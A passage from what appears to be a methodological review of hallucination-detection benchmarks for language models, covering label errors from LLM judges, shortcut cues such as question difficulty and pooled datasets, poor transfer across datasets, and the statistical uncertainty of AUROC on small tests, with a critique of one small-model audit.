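Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, studied more than question answering with short references. They applied six types of hallucination metric to the output of 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the metrics with human labels on five existing collections of dialogue and question-answering responses, not on the output of those 37 models.

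GPT-4 as judge agreed best with the human labels on average. Agreement was measured by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and other responses, weighted by the number of each. GPT-4 scored 0.74, with a range of 0.66 to 0.84 across the five collections, while guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. The Critic classifier, trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three collections but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the other two. A consistency metric from the UniEval toolkit had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.50, no better than chance.

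Most of the metrics also correlated weakly with one another, and agreement between them could be misleading. On two dialogue collections where most responses were hallucinated, the UniEval metric matched many of GPT-4's labels only because it labelled every response a hallucination.

Whether the larger of the 37 models seemed to hallucinate less depended on the metric. By GPT-4's verdicts, they hallucinated less on both datasets that Kulkarni and colleagues used. But Critic showed no significant effect of size on one dataset, and BERTScore showed none on the other.

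### What a judge should check

A judge needs a criterion, and the faithfulness and factuality senses of "hallucination" give two different ones. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) call them reference faithfulness and factual correctness in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference is "Jane Austen". The answer "Jane Austen, who published it in 1813" is factually correct but not faithful to the reference, which has no date. If the answer gave 1820 instead, it would be neither correct nor faithful.

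Valjakka and colleagues collected three models' answers to 300 randomly sampled questions and had a person label all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then judged the answers. All seven agreed with the first person substantially less than the second person did. When the prompt asked whether an answer was faithful to the reference, the judges tended to label correct answers as hallucinations. Asking whether the answer was factually correct reduced this bias for most combinations of judge and answering model. More capable judges were not necessarily less affected by the wording.

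This seems to conflict with the high agreement that Santilli and colleagues reported. But their annotators had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or doing research, whereas the people in the later study could look up claims elsewhere. A judge may therefore match people well at comparing meanings but be worse than they are at recognising true information that the reference doesn't contain.

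When a judge rejects true details because the reference omits them, length bias can return, since longer answers have more room for such details. This may also affect another result from Janiak and colleagues, in which a model was 70% accurate when asked for concise answers and 60% accurate when asked for detailed ones. They take this as evidence that longer answers contain more errors, but some of the difference could come from the judge rejecting true additions.

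Judges' prompts also differ in how they treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026), a detector study that uses a judge in place of ROUGE, groups them with correct answers. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt included example answers. A detector that rates refusals as likely hallucinations would score better under the first rule than under the second.

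### Auditing the labels

A human audit can estimate how often a judge errs. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, three experts labelled 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of them. Whether 97% is enough depends on the hallucination rate. If a model gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and a judge's only errors are to mislabel 30 of the correct ones, its labels are 97% accurate, but 30 of the 80 answers it labels as wrong are correct. If those errors are random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured at about 0.72.

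An audit should therefore report a and b separately. The evaluator can draw one random sample from the answers labelled wrong and another from those labelled correct, then have people check both without seeing the detector's scores. Suppose 20 of 100 answers labelled wrong are actually correct, and 5 of 100 labelled correct are actually wrong. The shrinkage factor is then 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75, and a measured AUROC of 0.74 implies a true one of 0.5 + 0.24 / 0.75 = 0.82.

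The correction works only if the labelling errors are random. To check whether they are, the evaluator can compare the detector scores and lengths of mislabelled answers with those of correctly labelled answers in the same true class. Chen and colleagues expect errors by annotators and judges to depend on the answer, and their human-checked benchmark includes four sets of noisy labels for studying the effects. Santilli and colleagues say the judge should not be the same model that the detector uses, because the two could then make the same mistakes.

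### Tasks with computable answers

Another solution is to use tasks whose answers a program can calculate. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such tasks called SALT. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its complement. Each task has one correct long answer, which a program compares with the model's answer item by item. No person or judge has to label anything, and the program can generate new problems that models have not seen in training.

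Amit and colleagues also simulated label errors on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong items. If 10% of the labels are randomly wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90, as the formula above predicts with a = b = 0.10. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.07 lower, and the score of one at chance would not change. Random errors therefore hide differences mostly among the best detectors. If the same share of labels were wrong on the items where errors do the most damage, the measured AUROC could fall by about 0.20.

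Using exact labels for more than 50 models, Amit and colleagues found that confidence scores identified wrong lines, such as rows of a matrix, better than wrong individual items. For many models, the AUROC for items within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.70. Because the labels were exact, labeling errors cannot explain these low values. Models trained to reason before answering were more accurate than otherwise identical ones, but their confidence scores were worse at separating correct items from wrong ones.

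Exact labels still depend on the rule for comparing answers. SALT compares the model's sequence with the correct one by position, so if the model leaves out one number, the program can mark every later number wrong even if the model calculated it correctly. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the two sequences, and measured accuracy rose, especially on logic problems. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong place is often as harmful as a wrong one. But a detector score that rises towards the end of an answer could benefit from this rule, much as length-based scores benefit from ROUGE.

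The tasks also differ from questions about people, places or events, where a model may repeat a misconception or invent a source. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence scores that did best on SALT also did best on other benchmarks. When they scored SALT line by line and ranked the confidence scores by AUROC, the rank correlation with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 0.68. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, was weak.

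## Does a high score show that hallucinations were detected?

Even with perfect labels, AUROC measures only how well a detector's scores separate answers labeled as hallucinated from those labeled as correct. If the two groups also differ in wording, topic or source, a detector can score well by using that difference alone. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. ROUGE labels make answer length a shortcut because they tend to mark long answers as wrong. Other shortcuts come from the way researchers collect the questions and answers.

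### Answers that the model did not write

The HaluEval benchmark pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one. Its developers got the false answers by telling ChatGPT to write something plausible but incorrect, as Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher describe in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025). A detector tested on HaluEval reads these prewritten answers. The false ones may differ in style from the correct ones, and a detector could learn to recognize that style.

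*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 more models. Its control was a score that only compares the wording of answers, counting shared words and giving rare ones more weight. This score uses no information from inside the model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

They also introduced DRIFT, a detector that compares the model's activations at four of its upper layers and feeds the differences to a linear classifier. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. The table compares the control with DRIFT and SAPLMA, the early activation classifier by Azaria and Mitchell.

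| Dataset | Wording control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth (answers from source texts) | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is the paper's best evidence, but a shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The model's own errors may also be harder to recognise than errors ChatGPT was prompted to make.

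The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. The printed formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, which gives only one number per pair, so it cannot rank one answer above the other. If the control instead compares each answer with the reference, it already has the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reply, in effect, that the detectors had it too, because the prompts for four of the datasets contained both answers. But SAPLMA, a trained classifier, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so not every detector could take advantage of this.

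Chen and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reference answer. They fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, to flag hallucinations, and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an untrained judge. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval but 0.67 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark. In both of these, the hallucinations occurred naturally. F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer, and their share was 50% on HaluEval but about 18% and 35% on the other two test sets. The published figures imply these rates, which do not have that problem:

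| Test set | Fine-tuned model: detection rate | Fine-tuned model: false-alarm rate | Judge: detection rate | Judge: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 99% | 0.1% | 87% | 24% |
| RAGTruth questions | 70% | 9% | 86% | 21% |
| TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% | 82% | 29% |

The judge did about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval, although its F1 was 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.62 on RAGTruth. Only the detector trained on HaluEval did much better on that dataset, which would be expected if training taught it how ChatGPT words deliberate falsehoods. Part of its advantage may also come from having more training examples, since HaluEval is much larger than the other two datasets.

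### Checking PARALLAX against itself

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as live-generated. They conclude that activation-based detection works on HaluBench and fails on RAGTruth, but their figures leave both conclusions in doubt.

The paper's text says that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table gives 0.78 for a classifier that measures how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another detector, PRISM. If the 0.78 is correct, the paper is wrong to call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark.

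The wording control's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.77 in the paper's main table but about 0.50 in a figure. The paper also states that DRIFT's score of 0.915 is 0.144 above the control, which matches 0.77. If 0.77 is correct, wording alone separates many of HaluBench's wrong answers from its correct ones, and DRIFT's score may partly reflect wording. The paper treats any score within 0.05 of the control as suspect. By that rule, DRIFT's result on TruthfulQA should count as suspect because it is only 0.04 above the control, but the paper accepts it as a genuine signal.

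The tested models also probably did not write the answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part came from six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. None of them is among the 12 models in PARALLAX. RAGTruth's human labels apply to those stored answers, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably processing text written by other models. HaluBench may have the same problem. PARALLAX lists exactly 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers with labels from the company PatronusAI, which suggests one fixed set of answers for all 12 models. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench was 0.90 with Gemma-3-4b and 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. A cue in the text itself, available to any model, would explain why model size made so little difference.

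*Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), calls this arrangement proxy inspection and asks researchers to report it openly, because the activations come from a model that did not write the answer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) defend the arrangement in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They feed a model answers built from a template and argue that its activations are a reasonable substitute, since the model cannot detect that it did not write the text. A given model does compute the same activations for a given text whether it wrote the text or only read it. But the model might never have written that text, and a detector for its errors has to work on the errors it makes.

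SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth with four models in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where each tested model wrote its own answers. It scored 0.46 in PARALLAX, which used prewritten answers. The two studies also used different models and labels, so the source of the answers may not be the only cause of the gap, but the comparison suggests that prewritten answers can hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

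The remedy is to have the tested model answer the questions, label those answers, and run every detector on them. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers, without the reference, would then show how well the labels can be predicted from wording alone.

### Knowing which questions are hard

Even when a detector is tested on live-generated answers, it can score well by using cues in the questions. Suppose a model answers 500 questions on an easy topic, 90% of them correctly, and 500 on a hard topic, 10% of them correctly. A detector gives every answer on the hard topic a score of 1 and every answer on the easy topic a score of 0. If we pick a wrong answer and a correct one at random, the wrong one has the higher score in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and ties in another 18%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90, though the detector has not used the answers. Within either topic,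 the AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several cues of this kind:

- **Topic.** A model that is weak in history will get more history questions wrong.
- **Question type.** Guessing gets half of two-choice questions right but almost no open-ended ones.
- **Incomplete references.** If the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli is physics, the labels mark other true answers as wrong. A detector can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

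Seo and colleagues measure the total effect of the question alone using a second model with little factual knowledge. This model, Sentence-BERT, is a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a question into a list of numbers reflecting its topic and form. They train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. The classifier isn't given Llama's activations or its answer, so its AUROC estimates how well the question alone predicts correctness. They then subtract this AUROC from that of a classifier that uses Llama's activations from just before it starts to answer.

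The question-only classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The table shows its scores on three of these datasets before and after Seo and colleagues removed an obvious cue. For ParaRel, which asks for simple facts, and Explain, which asks for longer answers, they tested on topics absent from the training data. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they removed the two-choice questions.

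| Dataset | Question only | Activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On the original ParaRel questions, most of the classifier's apparent success could be reproduced without Llama. Removing the cue also changed which method was best. Seo and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which they told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the first answer token as the score. This method scored 0.69 on the original questions, far below the activation classifier's 0.89, but on new topics it scored 0.73 and the activation classifier 0.70.

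Subtracting the question-only score assumes that the two effects add up, but AUROCs generally aren't additive. Suppose a detector in the two-topic example still ranks every answer on the hard topic above every answer on the easy one, but also separates wrong from correct answers perfectly within each topic. Its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99. Subtracting the question-only score of 0.90 leaves only 0.09, even though the detector is perfect within each topic. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a high question-only score limits how large the difference can be. This limit may also explain part of the increase from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel, which Seo and colleagues attribute to greater use of information about the model.

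A more direct check is to calculate the AUROC within each topic or question type and average the results. The question-only classifier is still a useful baseline because it can pick up cues that nobody thought to list.

### When difficulty is a legitimate cue

A classifier that predicts question difficulty well would let a system send hard questions to a stronger model or a human expert before anyone has written an answer, and would save the operator money. But its AUROC is not evidence that it recognised false answers.

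When a model is sampled several times on the same question, some answers may be right and others wrong, as with the question about sotorasib. A difficulty score is the same for all of them, so it cannot be used to decide which ones to withhold. Semantic entropy in its basic form has the same limitation because it assigns one number to the whole set of samples, though it does measure how uncertain this particular model is, which cannot be determined from the topic alone. To show that a detector recognises a false answer, an evaluator has to compare wrong and correct answers to the same question.

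If a developer improves the model's knowledge of history, a detector that learned to flag history questions will keep flagging them, and most of its flags will be false alarms.

In some datasets, the whole task is to judge the difficulty of the question. SelfAware tests whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?". Seo and colleagues point out that each question has the same label for every model, whatever the model knows, so a good score shows that a model understands the question but doesn't show that it knows its own limits.

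### Pooling several datasets

Combining datasets into one test creates the two-topic problem on a larger scale. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions, summarising articles, and describing structured data in prose. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, broke down the results of ReDeEP, a detector that weighs how much a model draws on the supplied text against how much it draws on its stored knowledge. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, one of the models whose answers RAGTruth contains:

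| Task | Share of answers with hallucinations | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Describing data | 82% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 35% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 34% | 0.58 |
| All three pooled | 50% | 0.73 |

ReDeEP's pooled AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task. Within the data description task, it ranked answers worse than chance, but giving those answers higher scores than answers from the other tasks still raised its pooled AUROC.

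Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that flags every data description and nothing else. It catches 54% of the hallucinated answers and flags 12% of the others, so its AUROC is (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same test, and two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. The task is also easy to recognise because the data arrive in JSON format, and a linear classifier on Llama's activations identified those prompts perfectly.

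Pooling has a smaller effect in Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*. They audited a commercial model that picks from listed options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text, so the study is only an analogy for hallucination detection. They used 6,020 questions from ten datasets, and the model's accuracy ranged from 37% to 85% across datasets. With the highest probability as the confidence score, the pooled AUROC was 0.82, while the AUROCs for single datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. They warn that the pooled figure overstates the model's performance because the score partly reflects which dataset a question came from.

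The low end of that range comes mostly from the smaller datasets. Weighting each dataset's AUROC by its number of questions gives an average of 0.79, so pooling added only about 0.03. The pooled figure is more misleading for someone who plans to use the model on one task, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols, where the AUROC was 0.62.

Pooling can also make a detector look worse. Yeats and colleagues tested three scores computed from the activations and attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B, using made-up answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts. On the largest errors, the best score for each subject had an AUROC of 0.92, 0.75 and 0.65. When the subjects were pooled, the three scores had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.60. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so comparisons across subjects were mostly noise.

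They corrected this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. If the answer was 2438, they also computed the score for 2433, 2436, 2437, 2439, 2440 and 2443, then measured how far the original's score stood out from the others. On the smallest errors, the pooled AUROC of one score rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Because the question is the same in every version, the method also removes much of the question's own effect on the score. But it is hard to apply outside arithmetic and dates, since someone must find the exact words that make the claim and think of suitable alternatives.

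### Testing on data the detector has not seen

Shortcuts are usually specific to one dataset, so testing a trained detector on another can expose them. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, again with Llama-2-7B. The detectors included two simple baselines that take the activations directly as input: logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

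| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

(A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.)

The most elaborate detectors were no better than logistic regression on RAGTruth, and none of the five did much better than guessing on SQuAD. The task shortcut inflated the pooled RAGTruth scores, which exaggerated the drop between the two datasets. On single RAGTruth tasks, logistic regression scored between 0.64 and 0.69. A version for question answering alone scored 0.69 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD, so most of its advantage over chance still disappeared, even though both datasets contain questions about a given text.

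ReDeEP needs no training on labelled answers, but its settings do need tuning. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, its AUROC with Llama-3-8B was 0.62 using settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 using settings chosen for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the settings chosen for Dolly lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72.

DRIFT transferred poorly too. In a separate test by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, a version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank correct answers as riskier than incorrect ones. The best transfer between datasets was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to the two datasets being of the same type, but they classify HaluEval as prewritten and HaluBench as live-generated. The result makes more sense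 if HaluBench's answers are also prewritten.

A detector that fails to transfer did not necessarily rely on a shortcut. A model's internal state may differ between misreading a passage and lacking a fact, so a detector could recognise the first kind of error and miss the second. Training on more varied data can improve transfer, as it did when Datta and colleagues trained one classifier on five languages instead of English alone. But until a detector passes a transfer test, its score applies only to the kind of data it was trained on.

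### What broader benchmarks add

Li and colleagues address several of these problems in OpenHalDet. Their 17 datasets range from trivia to computer code, and all 16 detectors score the same stored answers, which the tested model wrote itself. They calculate AUROC separately for each dataset before averaging, so a detector can't raise its score by telling datasets apart. The table shows results for four detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. MIND is a classifier trained on activations without human labels.

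| Task | SAPLMA | MIND | Token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (average) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics (average) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Code (average) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The detectors could clearly detect hallucinations in live-generated answers, and the activation classifiers often did best. But the results varied greatly by task. On summaries, no detector exceeded 0.70 with any of the four models. The ranking also changed between models. On multilingual reading questions, token probabilities scored 0.79 and SAPLMA scored 0.68 with Llama-3.2-3B, but with Qwen3-8B, token probabilities scored 0.60 and SAPLMA scored 0.64.

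These results don't show whether the detectors rely on cues in the questions or whether they would work on other datasets. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset, so it could learn which kinds of request usually go wrong. This might partly explain its 0.93 on tool calls. A classifier trained only on the questions, using the same split, would show how much. Token probabilities need no training, so their 0.83 on the same task cannot come from patterns learned in the training questions, although hard requests may still produce less confident answers.

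Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good benchmark needs: naturally occurring hallucinations, test labels checked by people, long source texts, training labels with realistic errors, statements that contradict the source as well as statements it does not support, answers from several models, and several subject areas. None of the 23 existing benchmarks they reviewed has all seven, so they built one that does, TRIVIA+. Its source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part. Detectors scored lower on the longest texts. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on texts over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

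The list does not require the tested model to have written the answers. TRIVIA+ contains natural answers from three models, which suits a judge that only reads text. An activation classifier on any other model would be tested on answers that model did not write.

Chen and colleagues also show why human labels matter. When they gave the judge three worked examples, its F1 was 0.69 against human labels but 0.93 against labels from a commercial language model. Much of the higher score must reflect the two language models agreeing with each other, including when both were wrong. OpenHalDet's labels all come from GPT-4o-mini, so a similar bias could favour detectors that make the same mistakes as that model.

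Even natural answers usually respond to questions that researchers chose. Ren and colleagues used 400 real conversations that people had with 25 different models in 2023, and had people label the 800 answers. The labelers found hallucinations in 31% of the answers and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. The researchers then tested six open models as judges, without training them for the task. The best, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64, which implies a detection rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.48.

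Ren and colleagues consider this inadequate for real use. But the people who labelled the first 200 conversations often disagreed too. Scoring one person's labels against another's gave an average F1 of 0.74, only about 0.10 above the best judge's score. One reason may be the broad definition of hallucination. A third of the hallucinations were answers that conflicted with the user's request, such as a description of amphetamine in reply to a question about how to make it. Such an answer may contain no false statements, so a detector that looks only for falsehoods would miss it and score lower.

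## What can a proof-of-concept evaluation establish?

A proof-of-concept evaluation is a first, small test of a detection idea, usually on a few models, a few datasets and a few hundred answers. The table lists four claims that papers make based on such tests, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score beats chance here | A confidence interval for AUROC that lies above 0.5, on live-generated answers with audited labels |
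| It beats a cheap baseline here | Both scores computed on the same answers, and a confidence interval for the difference that lies above 0 |
| It works on other models and data | Separate results on several models and datasets that played no part in building or tuning the detector |
| It is fit for use at a stated threshold | A threshold fixed in advance, detection and false-alarm rates on the questions users really ask, precision at the expected hallucination rate, and the running cost |

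Baselines that need little compute include answer length, token probabilities and a classifier given only the question. A paper that recommends a detector to everyone must establish the third claim, which an operator with one model and one task can skip.

A detector's success on one claim does not reliably predict its success on another. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of medical language models. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.47 on another set of medical questions. In *The Detectability Gap*, the share of errors that were hard to detect ranged from 16% to 77% across models.

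The fourth claim can fail even for an established detector. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers ran its answers through Lynx-70B, a language model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx caught nearly all the hallucinations, but its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57 because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers.

### Why 200 answers may be too few

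A test with 188 wrong answers and 12 correct ones gives 2,256 pairs for calculating the AUROC, but each correct answer is in 188 of them. One correct answer with an unusual score can therefore shift the result a lot.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the resulting standard error in 1982. Let U be the AUROC, w the number of wrong answers and c the number of correct ones. Then

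SE² = [U(1 − U) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − U²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − U²)] / (w × c).

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong answers both outscore the same correct answer, and Q₂ is the probability that one wrong answer outscores two random correct ones. These terms account for pairs that share an answer. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as Q₁ = U / (2 − U) and Q₂ = 2U² / (1 + U).

At an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ − U² is 0.0166 and Q₂ − U² is 0.0586. With 188 wrong answers and 12 correct ones, SE² is (0.1275 + 187 × 0.0166 + 11 × 0.0586) / 2,256 = 0.0017, so the standard error is 0.04. The table compares three tests with 200 answers each.

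| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 188 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.77–0.93 |
| 195 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.73–0.97 |

The size of the rarer class limits the precision of the estimate. With five correct answers, adding an unlimited number of wrong answers would lower the standard error only from 0.061 to 0.058.

These standard errors may be too small. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones. If the scores of correct answers are more spread out instead, the last two standard errors are 0.07 and 0.11. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores. The two methods agreed closely on most of 40 test sets, with the largest differences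 on those with only 8 and 16 positive cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* also warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one class is much rarer.

*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a more cautious rule, that the standard error is at most roughly 1 / (2√N), where N is the size of the rarer class. This limit is 0.14 for 12 correct answers and 0.22 for five.

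Researchers can do this calculation before they collect any data. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, based its calculation on expected groups of 41 and 152 patients and an expected AUROC of 0.75. The formula gave a standard error of 0.047, which the researchers judged small enough.

By the same formula, the first claim in the table needs little data. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.70, a test with 27 wrong and 27 correct answers has about an 80% chance of producing a confidence interval entirely above 0.5.

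Claims that a detector meets a performance threshold need more evidence. Suppose a detector catches all n hallucinations in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a miss rate as high as 3/n is still compatible with the result. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. The trained Qwen detector in HalluPeer caught all 20 hallucinated reviews, but by this rule its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

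The rule also applies to false alarms. To support a claim that a detector misses at most 1% of hallucinations, the test must include about 300 hallucinations, and the detector must catch them all. A model that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 6,000 questions to produce that many.

### Four detectors on two small models

An audit that Mittal and Mittal released in November 2026 shows how easily a small test can lead to an overly broad claim. They examined whether published rankings of detectors hold for the small models that run on phones and laptops. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both compressed to 4-bit precision, on 200 TriviaQA questions each. By their labels, Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen 5.

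The four detectors were token probabilities, semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a low-compute baseline that measures how many words an answer shares with five other sampled answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC with its 95% interval.

| Detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
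| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy came last on Llama and first on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the rankings "actively invert".

But four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 8 of these give a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative. If the rankings on the two models were unrelated, a correlation this strong would therefore arise a third of the time. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would arise 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time, so no result with four detectors could have passed the usual 5% significance test.

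The ranking on Qwen is also fragile. If word overlap had scored 0.02 higher, it would have come first, and the correlation would have been +0.20 instead of −0.80. The 195 wrong answers and 5 correct ones form 975 pairs, so 0.02 is about 20 pairs. Each correct answer is in 195 pairs, so a modest change in the score word overlap gave to one correct answer could have produced that shift.

The audit would show an inversion only if two detectors had a real difference on Llama and a real difference in the opposite direction on Qwen. Word overlap beat semantic entropy by 0.145 on Llama and lost to it by 0.019 on Qwen. The Llama difference might be real, but the Qwen difference is less than half the standard error of either score.

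The intervals for the four detectors overlap on both models, so the evidence doesn't demonstrate a difference between the detectors. The intervals are also wide enough that large differences remain possible. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge that so few correct answers should temper any claim about the ranking on either model. They still present the result as a counterexample to the assumption that rankings transfer, but a counterexample requires a difference that the data can establish.

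They also conclude that rankings from larger models do not carry over to small compressed ones. The audit can't show this, since it includes no larger or uncompressed model and calculates no correlation with a published ranking.

The result for the low-compute baseline is useful but narrower than the paper suggests. In one place the paper describes the baseline as needing no sampling, but it uses the same five samples as the other two sampling methods. It saves compute only by omitting the extra model that those methods use to compare meanings.

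The audit offers some support for the first claim, that the scores beat chance, but this support depends on the labels. Seven of the eight intervals lie above 0.5, and the eighth starts at 0.499.

### Were the labels sound?

Mittal and Mittal also ran their detectors on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They labelled each answer by comparing its words with a list of true and false options. All the AUROCs were close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.59. The labels implied that Llama was 62.0% accurate and Qwen 59.5%, which Mittal and Mittal call implausible because models of this size usually score below 30%. They attribute the low AUROCs to the labels and set the detectors' results aside.

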